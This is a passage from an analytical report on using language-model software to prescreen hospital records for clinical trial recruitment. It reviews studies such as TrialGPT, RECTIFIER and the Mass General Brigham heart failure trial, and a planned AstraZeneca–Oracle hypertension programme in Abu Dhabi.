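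BaxHTN's screening shows how often this kind of condition rules people out. *Baxdrostat Efficacy and Safety in Uncontrolled and Resistant Hypertension* (Flack, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,591 people were screened, 1,109 went on to a two-week placebo period, and 796, or 31% of those screened, entered the main trial. Blood pressure was the most common reason for failing screening, although the sites had presumably approached these people because they seemed likely to qualify. People found by software that searches old records will probably fail for this reason at least as often.

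Requiring more than one high reading helps software identify hypertension. The study *Predicting hypertension onset from longitudinal electronic health records with deep learning* counted readings as evidence of hypertension only if two in a row were high within 180 days. It also required a second kind of evidence, either a diagnosis code or a blood pressure medicine. A recruitment search could use the same rule for readings, but it would miss people who see a doctor only once a year.

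Some patients have "white-coat" pressure, which is high in the clinic because they are nervous but normal at home. Repeated clinic readings don't solve this problem, because they may all be high and make the record look like that of someone with uncontrolled hypertension. Doctors can detect the difference with home readings or a cuff that the patient wears for 24 hours, but many files contain neither. Such a patient could be a correct match for BaxHTN, which decided eligibility on clinic readings, but a false match for Bax24, a related baxdrostat trial that also required an average of at least 130 over 24 hours.

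Medicines cause a different problem, because a hospital record normally shows what a doctor prescribed, not what the patient took. The study *Genome-wide study of resistant hypertension identified from electronic health records*, for example, had to rely on prescriptions to identify patients' treatment. A man who doesn't take his tablets may have high blood pressure and three drugs on file, just like a man whose three drugs don't work, but only the second man belongs in a trial of a fourth drug. Pharmacy records would help a little, since they show whether a patient collected the tablets.

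This had already caused trouble for baxdrostat in an earlier trial called HALO. The drug did no better than placebo, and more than a third of patients had very low levels of it in their blood. Blood pressure in the placebo group fell by 16.6 mmHg, and Flack and colleagues suggest that patients may have started taking their ordinary medicines more reliably once they were in a trial. In BaxHTN, staff therefore made checks that a search of old records cannot replace. They watched participants take their usual drugs and counted their pills during the placebo period, and participants had to have taken at least 80% of them to continue.

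Researchers also define the condition differently. In *Characterization of resistant hypertension in a statewide electronic health record-based database*, McDonough, Hogan and colleagues (2018) counted anyone who needed four or more drugs as having resistant hypertension, whatever their blood pressure. Someone whose systolic pressure was a healthy 125 on four drugs would fit that definition but could not have joined BaxHTN. A developer who reuses an existing label for "resistant hypertension" may therefore find patients who cannot take part.

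Two definitions of the same condition can select very different patients. Lee and colleagues ran their automatically written query for uncontrolled hypertension on records from the Asan Medical Center, a large hospital in Seoul, and compared the result with patients found through a published set of codes. Only 18% of the patients in either group were in both. The larger group included 48% of the patients in the smaller one, and the two figures together imply that it was about twice as large. The researchers did not read the patients' charts, so the published codes may also be wrong. Their query for type 1 diabetes, which is easier to define, reached an overlap of 81% on the same measure.

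### What a match rate means

Developers usually report three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients that a system flags, and specificity is the share of ineligible patients that it leaves out. Neither is enough alone, because a program that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are eligible, and it determines how much of the staff's review of flagged records is useful.

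Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, which here means the share of the searched patients who are eligible:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a health system searches 100,000 patients, of whom 1,000 (1%) are eligible. Software with 90% sensitivity finds 900 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 ineligible patients.

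| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Ineligible patients flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 48% |

In this case, more than five out of six patients flagged at 95% specificity are ineligible. If a nurse needs 20 minutes for each flagged file, reviewing the list takes 1,950 hours at 95% specificity and 630 hours at 99%.

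A rule that works well in one group of patients may not work well in another where the condition is less common. *Identification of Hypertension in Electronic Health Records Through Computable Phenotype Development* tested several rules for finding people with hypertension in 233 records from Indiana. The broadest rule found nearly everyone with the condition, but it also flagged half of those without it. Even so, 83.5% of the people it flagged had hypertension, because 72% of the sample did. If only 1% of the sample had hypertension, about 2% of the people flagged would have it.

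Developers can use this effect by searching in stages. Suppose a query on age, blood pressure and medicines cuts the 100,000 patients to 10,000 and keeps all 1,000 eligible ones. Prevalence is now 10%, so software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would produce 900 true and 450 false matches, a positive predictive value of 67%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the patients who remain after the query resemble each other more and are harder to tell apart.

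Accuracy on single conditions can also overstate how well software matches patients to a trial, because a trial has many conditions. Suppose there are 20 and the software judges each correctly 95% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right for only 36% of patients (0.95 to the twentieth power). A system that flags only patients it judges to meet every condition would then miss almost two-thirds of the eligible ones. It would make few false matches, because a patient who fails one condition would be flagged only if the software misjudged that condition and got the other 19 right, which would happen about 2% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each judgement to 99% would allow the system to find 82% of eligible patients.

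In practice, errors are not independent, because one fault can cause several wrong judgements about the same patient. If a patient's medicines list is out of date, the software may get the number of drugs, the diuretic and the dose all wrong, while a patient with a complete file may produce no errors. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of patients, the software would judge the other 95% perfectly. A real system whose errors cluster this way should judge between 36% and 95% of patients without error, and developers have to check every judgement for each patient to find the actual figure.

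*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three language models with human reviewers on 341 patient-trial pairs. The models' sensitivity ranged from 83% to 92%, and they disagreed with the reviewers more often as the criteria got longer. This is a good reason to split a rule like BaxHTN's on medicines into shorter parts before giving it to a model.

### From Watson to TrialGPT

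Hospitals searched their records for trial candidates long before language models could read notes. Some programs used rules that programmers wrote by hand, while others extracted key facts from patients' records and used them to filter a list of trials. Rules take little computing power and are easy to inspect, but someone has to adapt them to each trial and often to each hospital. They also work poorly when doctors phrase the same thing in many different ways.

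IBM Watson for Clinical Trial Matching was the best-known of the earlier systems. Morrison and colleagues, who class it as rule-based, report that enrolment in breast cancer trials rose by 80% in a pilot at the Mayo Clinic in 2016. The clinic had also assigned coordinators to screen patients, so the software may not account for the whole increase. Morrison and colleagues add that systems of this generation often worked poorly at other hospitals or with other patients or trials. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

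Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health then introduced TrialGPT in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024). From a summary of one patient, it picks possible trials from a large register, checks the patient against each criterion and ranks the trials. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, TrialGPT could find more than 90% of the relevant trials while keeping less than 6% of the collection for closer reading. It also reduced clinicians' screening time by 42.6% in one test. Unlike the rule-based systems, it needed no new rules or training examples for each trial.

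TrialGPT was built to help a doctor choose among many possible trials for one patient, whereas a sponsor such as AstraZeneca needs to find many patients for one trial. Both tasks involve judging whether a patient meets each of a trial's conditions, but finding patients means going through thousands of long, untidy records instead of one neat summary. Researchers have also studied patient searches less. Of the 31 studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, ten dealt only with finding trials for a patient and two only with finding patients for a trial, while most of the rest combined tasks.

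### Results on real records

About half of the studies in that review used only synthetic or otherwise public test data, which tend to be shorter and cleaner than hospital records. Tests on real records are a better guide to what AstraZeneca and Oracle could expect, but most have been small.

The work closest to AstraZeneca and Oracle's plan is *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026), from San Antonio, Texas. The team adapted TrialGPT to find patients for a single trial, apparently of a treatment for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. They replaced its commercial language model with Mistral 7B, a small open model that ran on the university's own computers, so no patient data left the institution. The software processed the notes of 149 patients, 11 of whom experts judged eligible. It found nine of the 11 and wrongly flagged three others, for a sensitivity of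 81.8%, a specificity of 97.8% and a positive predictive value of 75%.

These figures are rough because only 11 patients were eligible, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 52% to 95%. All 149 people were patients of one specialist, so an unusually large share (7%) were eligible. In a wider search where 1% of patients qualified, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 27%.

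The software scored the two patients it missed just below the cut-off, so a slightly lower cut-off would have caught them. It also wrongly flagged two people with Lewy body disease, a different form of dementia, and one with a recent heart problem that should have ruled the patient out for safety. The last kind of error would matter most in a hypertension trial, because many of its exclusions concern the heart and kidneys.

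Syed and colleagues also compared the software with a trial screener, who found only four of the 11 eligible patients. The comparison tested one screener on one trial, using 55 patients whom the software had already scored as moderate or strong candidates, so it does not show that software generally finds twice as many patients as staff do. Still, the screener seems to have left out borderline cases, and a busy coordinator elsewhere might do the same.

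Other tests on real patients support using language models to read notes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes RECTIFIER, a system that retrieves passages from clinical notes and has a language model answer questions about them. In a heart failure trial, its answers on 13 criteria were 97.9% to 100% accurate, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff. The difference was particularly clear for symptoms of heart failure, which doctors tend to describe in words.

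A language model and fixed rules can also work together. *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* describes a system that uses a language model to extract facts from German memory clinic reports and fixed rules to decide whether patients could receive lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. The system was 94% accurate on 99 reports set aside for testing. Accuracy fell to 80% when a rule-based program extracted the facts instead. Both versions used the same rules for the decision, so the improvement came from better extraction. This design would suit a trial like BaxHTN because rules can check its many numerical limits.

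*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with real patients. It evaluated TrialGPT 2.0, the successor to the original system, on 288 past cases, mostly involving cancer, from five American organisations. At four of the organisations, the system's top ten suggestions included at least one clinician-recommended trial in 91% of cases. At the fifth, clinicians compared 100 patients with nine trials each, and the system's assessments exactly matched their consensus on 89% of the 900 pairs.

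Two clinicians each reviewed half of those 100 patients with the software's help and half without it. With help, their average time per patient fell from 130 seconds to 58, not counting the time they spent reading the patient's notes. Their overall agreement with the consensus barely changed, at 94.0% with help and 94.2% without. Both figures are probably too high, because the clinicians' own answers formed part of the consensus. They made fewer serious errors with help, confusing a very suitable trial with an unsuitable one, or the reverse, in five pairs rather than 16. The software alone made this mistake in 11 pairs, so the clinicians and the software together made fewer serious errors than either did separately.

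Fang and colleagues then tried the system with a group of cancer specialists in Chicago who were choosing trials for current patients. Over six months and 27 cases, the specialists recommended 54 trials. The software alone had found 37 of them, the usual staff search alone had found nine, and both had found eight. Ten patients for whom staff had found nothing suitable received at least one recommendation.

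These specialists also recommended only 45 of the software's 339 suggestions, although they judged only 12 to be ineligible. In the other 282 cases, the patient could have joined the trial, but the specialists did not recommend it, often because a standard treatment was better or the patient was too frail. Accurate matching can therefore still produce few invitations, and this could happen with hypertension too. If the invented woman takes her propranolol for migraine, she is on only two blood pressure drugs, and her doctor might prefer to add a third that has been in use for decades before suggesting an experimental one.

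The system also made mistakes by applying criteria too literally. It rejected one patient for a trial of first treatments because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The specialists knew that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer was effectively untreated. BaxHTN's four-week rule on spironolactone could cause a simpler error. Software that applied the rule literally would reject a patient who stopped the drug three weeks ago, while a coordinator would make a note to check again next week.

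Fang and colleagues did not follow the patients to enrolment, so none of this shows that more people join trials. Researchers have tested this in randomised trials of other AI prescreening systems.

### Missing information and cost

VERDICT's developers tested their system on 363 pairs of synthetic patients and trials using a small language model, GPT-5-mini. It disagreed with the official answer in 59 of them. In 31, it interpreted the criteria correctly but made a different assumption about something missing from the patient's record. Only ten disagreements came from misreading the text. Another 14 arose because the official answers were less strict than the criteria about which patients were suitable.

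A better language model would therefore fix only some of the errors. If a patient's file contains no potassium result, someone has to order the test or decide what to assume. The problem is likely to be larger with real records, which contain contradictions and gaps that synthetic patients lack. AstraZeneca and Oracle could reduce it by agreeing with hospitals in advance which missing facts the software may assume and which it must pass to a nurse. Using the same rules at every site would also make results easier to compare.

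Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Morrison and colleagues found costs ranging from 2 cents to $15.88 for checking one patient against one trial with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The lowest and highest figures came from the same research group, which reduced the cost mainly by retrieving only the relevant passages for the model to read. Another group spent 17 cents per check with a smaller model it had trained for the task, compared with $6.18 for GPT-4. At those rates, checking 100,000 patients would cost $17,000 with the smaller model and $618,000 with GPT-4. A database query that first removes most of the unsuitable patients would reduce either total.

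Staff time can cost more than the software. At an assumed $40 an hour, reviewing the 5,850 patients flagged in the earlier example would cost $78,000. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would save about $53,000, so a hospital could pay several times as much for the more accurate model and still spend less overall.

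## From a match to an enrolled patient

A patient flagged by the software must still pass staff review, the treating doctor's judgement and screening tests, and give consent, before joining a trial. AstraZeneca and Oracle have said very little about how their plan would handle these steps. The evidence on how many patients drop out before enrolling, and on whether AI changes how many enrol, comes from other hospitals and mostly concerns cancer and heart disease.

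### The steps after a match

The 58-year-old woman in the earlier example, who had a systolic pressure of 152 and no potassium result, would first appear on a research nurse's list, and the nurse would check her file for problems the search had missed. Such checks can remove many candidates even when the software works. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston that emailed trial suggestions to cancer doctors. A research assistant reviewed 1,158 of the emails before they went out and held back 269 (23%). The AI had made a mistake in only 46 of those cases. More often the patient had a problem that rules people out of most trials, such as uncontrolled cancer in the brain. In another 30 cases, the patient had already started a different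 treatment.

The treating doctor may also decide against a trial. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the Chicago specialists decided against most of the software's suggestions. *Oncologist-Reported Barriers and Facilitators to Offering Cancer Clinical Trials to Their Patients* found that doctors and patients discussed trials in only 6 of 50 appointments. The obstacle the researchers confirmed most often was strict eligibility criteria, so some of these doctors probably had no suitable trial to mention.

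If the doctor approves, someone has to find time for the consent conversation. Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), writing from a cancer centre in Jerusalem, say in *From matching to facilitation* that this typically takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Unless a research nurse takes over, it can therefore take as much of a doctor's time as three to six appointments.

Many cancer patients agree to join a trial when asked. *When Offered to Participate* (Unger, Hershman and colleagues, 2020) combined 35 American studies covering 9,759 patients who had been offered a place in a trial, and found that 55% agreed (95% confidence interval 49% to 61%). The rate was 58% at academic centres and 45% at community ones, where most Americans with cancer are treated. Black patients agreed about as often as white patients, contrary to a common belief. Rates were higher in the newer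 studies, at about 66% for those centred on years after 2010 and 51% for the rest.

The studies differed widely, and the average depends partly on which patients are counted as having been offered a trial. Unger and colleagues left out patients who died before they could enrol and those whose doctors decided against the trial. Including them, and others who could not have joined, lowers the average only to 53%. Among patients who refused a treatment trial, 24% preferred another treatment or wanted to choose their own, 8% feared side effects, and 7% disliked taking part in an experiment or having their treatment assigned at random.

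People with high blood pressure may agree to join a trial less often than people with cancer. They often feel well and have many approved drugs to try, while someone with cancer may hope that a trial drug will work where others have failed. People found through a records search can also be much less likely to join than people asked in a clinic. In the body-weight study described earlier, only 2.7% of the people invited enrolled.

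More patients are lost after they consent. In the Dana-Farber study, 588 patients consented to a trial and 444 enrolled, a loss of about a quarter. *Video intervention increases participation of black breast cancer patients in therapeutic trials* reports that of 39 patients who signed consent forms, 27 enrolled, 11 were ineligible because of new laboratory results or a change in their disease, and one withdrew. The loss was much larger in BaxHTN, where only 31% of the people screened entered the main trial. The woman in the example could still be excluded at this point if her potassium was too high or her next blood pressure reading was 135.

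### A randomised trial in heart failure

The most direct test of AI prescreening took place at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts and New Hampshire. Ozan Unlu and colleagues tested RECTIFIER, the note-reading system described earlier, while recruiting for a heart failure study called COPILOT-HF. They published the results in JAMA in 2025 as *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*.

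COPILOT-HF compares two ways of using remote care to get patients onto the recommended heart failure drugs, according to *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy*. One group receives education first and joins a remote clinic after three months, while the other starts both at once. Nobody receives an experimental drug, so patients should be more willing to join than they would be for a trial like BaxHTN.

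A database query first picked out possible candidates, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 of them to two groups. In one group, staff read the patients' notes to check the remaining 13 criteria. In the other, RECTIFIER read the notes and staff briefly checked the patients it rated eligible. Blood (2025) reports in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* that staff spent the same number of hours each week on each group. The people who then telephoned eligible patients did not know which method had found them.

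| | Staff alone | AI with a staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,234 | 2,242 |
| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The main outcome was how quickly patients were found to be eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning patients in the AI group were found eligible at roughly 1.8 times the rate of those in the manual group. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

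The AI group probably did better because staff got through more records, not because RECTIFIER recognised eligible patients whom staff would have missed. Blood gives eligibility rates of about 21% or 22% for both men and women in both groups. The manual group's overall rate was only 12.7%, so the rates by sex presumably cover only patients whose records staff had reviewed. If so, staff working alone had reviewed roughly 1,300 of their 2,234 records by the end, while the AI group had reviewed nearly all of its records. With more time, the manual group might have found about 480 eligible patients, slightly more than the AI group found.

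In a fixed pool of patients, then, this kind of software may speed up enrolment without adding many patients in the end. That is still useful to a sponsor, because slow trials are expensive. It also means the benefit depends on how far behind a hospital's staff are in reviewing files. A site that already reviews every suitable file each week would gain much less.

The table also shows that 423 of the 458 eligible patients in the AI group (92%) did not enrol. If RECTIFIER had found another 46 eligible patients and they had enrolled at the same 7.6% rate, the trial would have gained three or four participants. Raising that rate to 10% among the original 458 would have added about 11. At the observed rates, enrolling 100 people would take about 6,400 records and 1,300 eligible patients with AI, or 11,800 records and 1,500 eligible patients without it.

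The 7.6% is far below the 55% that Unger and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Everyone in the cancer studies had received an offer to join a trial, whereas some of the 423 may never have answered the phone. Those who did answer heard about the study from a caller rather than their own doctor. AstraZeneca and Oracle's programme could resemble either, depending on who contacts the patients.

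The size of the effect is uncertain because only 54 patients enrolled across both groups. The difference between the groups was 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35 points calculated from the counts, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the observed difference. Unlu suggested that AI could almost halve the time a trial takes to enrol its patients, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. That would require a steady supply of unreviewed records and enough callers to keep up with the longer list.

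The trial also covered a single hospital group, where 88% of the patients were white and the average age was 75. Mass General Brigham reported no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through the two methods, but so few enrolled that only a very large difference would have shown up. Staff in the AI group checked only the patients whom RECTIFIER accepted, so they would not have noticed anyone it wrongly rejected. Three of the researchers, including Unlu and Blood, hold shares in AIwithCare, a company in a closely related business.

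### Faster review does not always mean more enrolments

Reviewing charts faster, finding more eligible patients and enrolling more patients are separate results, and a hospital can achieve one without the others. Reports on these tools often conflate them, and few studies have measured all three.

The time saving reported for the original TrialGPT came from a small test in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, in which two doctors judged six partly invented patients against six cancer trials. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review from August 2026, notes that nobody has yet shown such savings in routine work at trial sites.

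A randomised comparison on real cancer records found that AI did not save staff time. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Ravi Parikh of Emory University and colleagues used the records of 355 people with lung or colorectal cancer to compare staff working alone, AI working alone and staff working with AI. Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that staff with AI were 76% accurate and staff alone 71%. Both took about 37 minutes per chart. Parikh thinks staff with AI spent less time looking for information and more time checking the software's answers.

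The effect on accuracy varied by criterion. For biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that many cancer trials require, accuracy rose from 81% to 91%. For a standard score of how well patients manage daily life, the AI's help made staff less accurate. To explain results like these, Parikh says staff sometimes accepted badly wrong answers from the AI, which psychologists call automation bias. They also rejected some correct answers out of scepticism, and on those criteria they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

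Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* adds that the AI alone was less accurate overall than staff. In it, Parikh estimates that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. These are projections, because the study used old records and nobody enrolled in a trial as a result. Review took as long as before, so the extra offers would have to go to eligible patients whom staff now reject by mistake.

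Mendel.ai funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the company announced in 2024 that an interim analysis showed faster and more accurate prescreening. The final results supported only the accuracy claim.

Differences in how staff used the software may explain why AI saved time in the heart failure trial but not in Parikh's study. At Mass General Brigham, RECTIFIER could reject a patient without anyone opening the file, so staff read far fewer charts. Parikh's reviewers read every chart alongside the AI's answers. A hospital that wants to save time therefore has to let the software reject patients without a staff check. It could limit the harm by having a nurse read a random sample of the rejected files each month, which would also help estimate how many eligible patients the software misses.

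A larger study published in 2026 reported much faster screening but did not track enrolment. Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues followed 3,804 patients with advanced cancer for a year, using a system that combines language models with fixed medical rules. According to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 patient-trial pairs that the system screened, and the median screening time fell from about 120 minutes to 30. The study had no randomised control group. CancerNetwork also cites 120 minutes as a general estimate from earlier research, so part of the saving may reflect a high starting figure. Patients averaged more than four confirmed matches each but could normally join only one trial at a time, so their difficulty was presumably choosing and joining one.

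At the Cleveland Clinic, software found far more candidates for a trial in polycythemia vera, a rare blood cancer, than staff had. The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* reports that the system narrowed 4.7 million records to 904 people with the disease, 22 of whom appeared eligible. By the time the trial closed, it had identified 50 candidates, and staff confirmed all of them. Using their usual methods, staff had prescreened nine patients in a year, enrolled four and treated three.

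According to the headline, the tool "improves enrollment", but the article doesn't give the number of the 50 people who joined. The trial would have gained about 22 participants if they enrolled at the same rate as the nine people staff had found, or about four if they enrolled at the same rate as the heart failure patients at Mass General Brigham.

| Study | Faster chart review | More eligible patients found | More patients enrolled |
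|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure trial, Mass General Brigham | Yes | Yes, in the same staff hours | Yes, 35 and 19 |
| Parikh's comparison | No | Better accuracy on old records | Not measured |
| Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues | Yes, without a randomised comparison | No control group | Not measured |
| Cleveland Clinic | Yes, by the clinic's account | Yes, 50 and 9 | No figure for patients found by AI |
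| Dana-Farber emails | Not measured | Not measured | No |

*AI-based augmentation of oncology clinical trials* (Villa, Eadie and colleagues, 2026), which Parikh co-wrote, calls for rigorous prospective validation. For recruitment software, that should mean counting the people who enrol.

### Why alerting doctors may change little

Some of the older systems also tried to alert clinicians to trials automatically, since a doctor who doesn't know that a patient qualifies cannot offer the trial. Cincinnati Children's Hospital built a screener that read both coded data and notes. Ni, Bermudez and colleagues (2019), in *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility*, tested it in the emergency department, where staff have only a short time to find and approach a family. Meystre, Heider and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance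 and provider alert system*, tried a similar system in South Carolina that also notified doctors and research teams.

The Dana-Farber study tested this idea on a much larger scale. Mazor and colleagues randomly assigned 20,707 patients with solid tumours, placing two-thirds in a group whose doctors could receive emails about trials. An AI model analysed new scan reports each day. When it classified a patient's cancer as having grown and predicted that a change of treatment was likely, the doctor received a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetic features.

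Over 17 months, 2.20% of patients in the email group and 2.03% of those in the control group enrolled in a treatment trial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Enrolment was also similar among the 2,127 patients the AI picked out at least once, at 18.1% in the email group and 18.5% in the control group. Having the research assistant remove unsuitable emails first made no difference either. Among patients who started a new treatment, more consented to a trial in the email group than in the control group (27.5% compared with 23.3%), but this was one of many comparisons and their enrolment did not clearly rise.

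One possible explanation is alert fatigue, the tendency of doctors to ignore alerts when they receive too many. These emails alone are very unlikely to have caused it, since the system sent 2,136 of them to 151 doctors, or about 14 each over the whole period, and nobody used the link to opt out. But doctors were already receiving other notifications, and Mazor and colleagues acknowledge that one more source may have little effect on a busy doctor. Doctors answered the attached survey for only 12% of the emails, although in most of those answers they agreed that the patient might need a new treatment.

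Another explanation is that specialists at a leading cancer centre probably know most of the trials in their field already and may have learned little from the emails. The matching also covered tumour genetics and the likely timing of treatment but few of the other criteria. Alerts might help more with a family doctor who sees hundreds of patients with high blood pressure and has never heard of the trial. The Dana-Farber result is a reason to test whether they do before building alerts into every hospital's software.

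The emails also went only to the treating doctors, who had to take every further step. In the heart failure trial, dedicated staff telephoned the patients directly. That difference may matter more than the quality of the matching. AstraZeneca and Oracle could easily test its effect by giving some hospitals alerts alone and others alerts and a trained caller.

### Whether finding patients is the bottleneck

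AstraZeneca and Oracle assume that trials would fill faster if doctors could find more suitable patients. Yaacov and colleagues argue that finding patients is no longer a main obstacle in cancer trials. They cite the Dana-Farber study and enrolment rates that have barely changed in two decades, even though matching has improved. They accept that the study tested only one way of delivering the information. In the heart failure trial, better prescreening did raise enrolment, which is evidence against the strongest version of their view.

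An earlier analysis by Joseph Unger, who also led the study of how patients answered trial offers, allows a rough estimate of how much prescreening could add. *Structural, Clinical, and Physician/Patient Barriers to Clinical Trial Participation* combined 13 American studies of 8,883 cancer patients. The results below are per 1,000 patients.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| No suitable trial at their hospital | 556 |
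| Trial available, but patient ineligible | 215 |
| Eligible, but not asked or declined | 148 |
| Joined a trial | 81 |

Fred Hutch's *Structural and clinical barriers keep 3 of 4 cancer patients from participating* (2019) attributes 22.9% of cases to doctors not asking or patients refusing. That figure appears to include the 8.1% of patients who took part, so the true share is about 15%.

In this group, 229 patients were eligible for a trial at their own hospital, and 81 joined. If 55% of patients agree when asked, doctors asked about 147 of them and never asked the other 82. Finding all 229 and offering them a trial would then raise enrolment from 81 to about 126. Opening trials at the hospitals that had none could instead raise it to about 182, if patients there qualified and joined at the same rates as the others. Both figures are rough because they combine averages from different studies.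 On these numbers, failing to find and ask patients limits enrolment in cancer trials, but the lack of a local trial limits it more.

Distance is part of the same problem. Unger and colleagues found that only 4% of patients who declined a treatment trial gave travel as the reason, but that figure excludes patients who were never offered one. Patients who live far from a trial site often attend a hospital that has no trial to offer, so they appear in the first row of the table instead. Software can identify them, but they still need transport or a site closer to home.

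As a sponsor, AstraZeneca needs only enough people to fill its own trials, not a trial for every patient with a disease. It can choose hospitals that have many suitable patients. Once those sites are open, patients there have a local trial, so finding the suitable ones becomes a larger part of the remaining problem. The companies' assumption is therefore more reasonable for filling one drug company's trials than for widening access.

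Longer lists can still overwhelm the people who have to act on them. At Mass General Brigham, the AI group produced 174 more eligible patients than the manual group, and someone had to phone each one. If the extra calls had displaced work on consent or follow-up visits, the gain would have shrunk. Trials also run out of places. Kenneth Kehl, one of the Dana-Farber researchers, said in a comment published by The ASCO Post that hospitals generally lack a central, reliable record of which trials have openings for which patients. At another unit, which runs early cancer trials, software and experts disagreed mainly because a trial had no free place or the referral was incomplete, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI may be key to streamline patient allocation to clinical trials*.

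Finding patients earlier can ease some of these difficulties. If a nurse learns on Monday that a patient with an appointment the following week may qualify, the nurse has time to ask the doctor, check that the trial has a place and send the patient something to read. The lab can run the missing potassium test on the blood sample taken for the patient's routine tests. Consent can take 60 to 90 minutes, but it may be quicker if the patient has already read about the trial. Timing should be less of a problem with high blood pressure than with cancer, where a match may be useful only until the next treatment starts.

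Yaacov and colleagues propose using AI for these later steps as well. It could show trials beside the standard treatments when a doctor is choosing between them, estimate each patient's travel, prepare the referral and write a plain summary of the visits involved. They also want hospitals to record why patients decline. If most refusals at a hospital concern travel, the sponsor could pay for transport or arrange visits at a nearby clinic. These proposals are not supported by trial results. Peled has received fees and research support from several drug companies, including AstraZeneca.

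## The first programme: high blood pressure in Abu Dhabi

AstraZeneca and Oracle want to begin in Abu Dhabi with M42, which runs hospitals there and Malaffi, the emirate's medical-records exchange. The programme would look for people whose blood pressure remains high, help doctors treat them and invite some of them to join trials. AstraZeneca sells a new drug for patients like these, so the search could bring it customers as well as trial participants.

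### What the programme would do

EconoTimes gives the fullest account. The partners would test AI built into clinics' routine work. It would help care teams identify patients whose blood pressure is still high, support treatment that follows medical guidelines, and find possible participants for selected trials. Qualified professionals would review the matches. Stan describes the same uses as a sequence, in which doctors find the patients, treat them according to guidelines and then sign more of them up for trials.

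It matters to patients whether ordinary care or trial recruitment comes first. Suppose a man takes one blood pressure drug and has a systolic pressure of 155. European and American guidelines recommend adding a second drug and, if necessary, a third. He would then probably reach a healthy pressure within a few months and not need an experimental drug. He could not have joined a trial like BaxHTN before then, because it required patients to be taking at least two drugs at the highest doses they could tolerate. Trials of that kind need patients whose blood pressure stays high despite good ordinary care, so that care has to come first.

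The two aims can still conflict later on. If a patient's pressure stays high on three drugs, guidelines usually recommend adding spironolactone, a cheap, decades-old drug. BaxHTN excluded anyone who had taken it in the previous four weeks. Prescribing it promptly would therefore remove a patient from the pool for a similar trial, while waiting for the trial would delay a treatment that works. The programme's designers would have to decide whether the doctor's screen suggests the drug or the trial first.

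The partners have not named the trials or hospitals, or given a start date, number of patients or measures of success. "Selected trials" could mean only AstraZeneca's or any suitable trial open in the emirate. The partners also have not said what blood pressure they count as uncontrolled. Doctors long used a systolic limit of 140 mmHg, but several guidelines now aim for less than 130, so a patient with a reading of 135 could count as controlled or uncontrolled.

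Treating patients and recruiting them for trials are separate aims, and each needs its own measure. M42 could judge the care by the share of patients who reach their blood pressure target within six months, and the recruitment by the number who enrol in trials. A programme that enrolled 50 people but left thousands untreated would do well only on recruitment.

Aletihad News Center reported a cooperation agreement with M42, but the companies have not published it, so it is unclear how firmly M42 has committed itself.

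### M42 and its earlier agreements

Two Abu Dhabi groups, Mubadala Investment Company and G42, created M42 in 2023 by merging their health businesses, and they are its shareholders (M42, 2026). Mubadala, a sovereign investor, contributed a hospital network founded in 2006. G42, a group of AI companies, contributed a health technology company founded in 2018. M42's hospitals include Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, Danat Al Emarat and Healthpoint. It also owns IROS, a contract research organisation, which runs trials for sponsors.

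One group, M42, could therefore treat the patients, operate the record exchange and earn money from running the trial. That would spare AstraZeneca and Oracle many separate negotiations. It would also give M42 a financial reason to want high enrolment, so its approval of a recruitment plan would not be an independent check.

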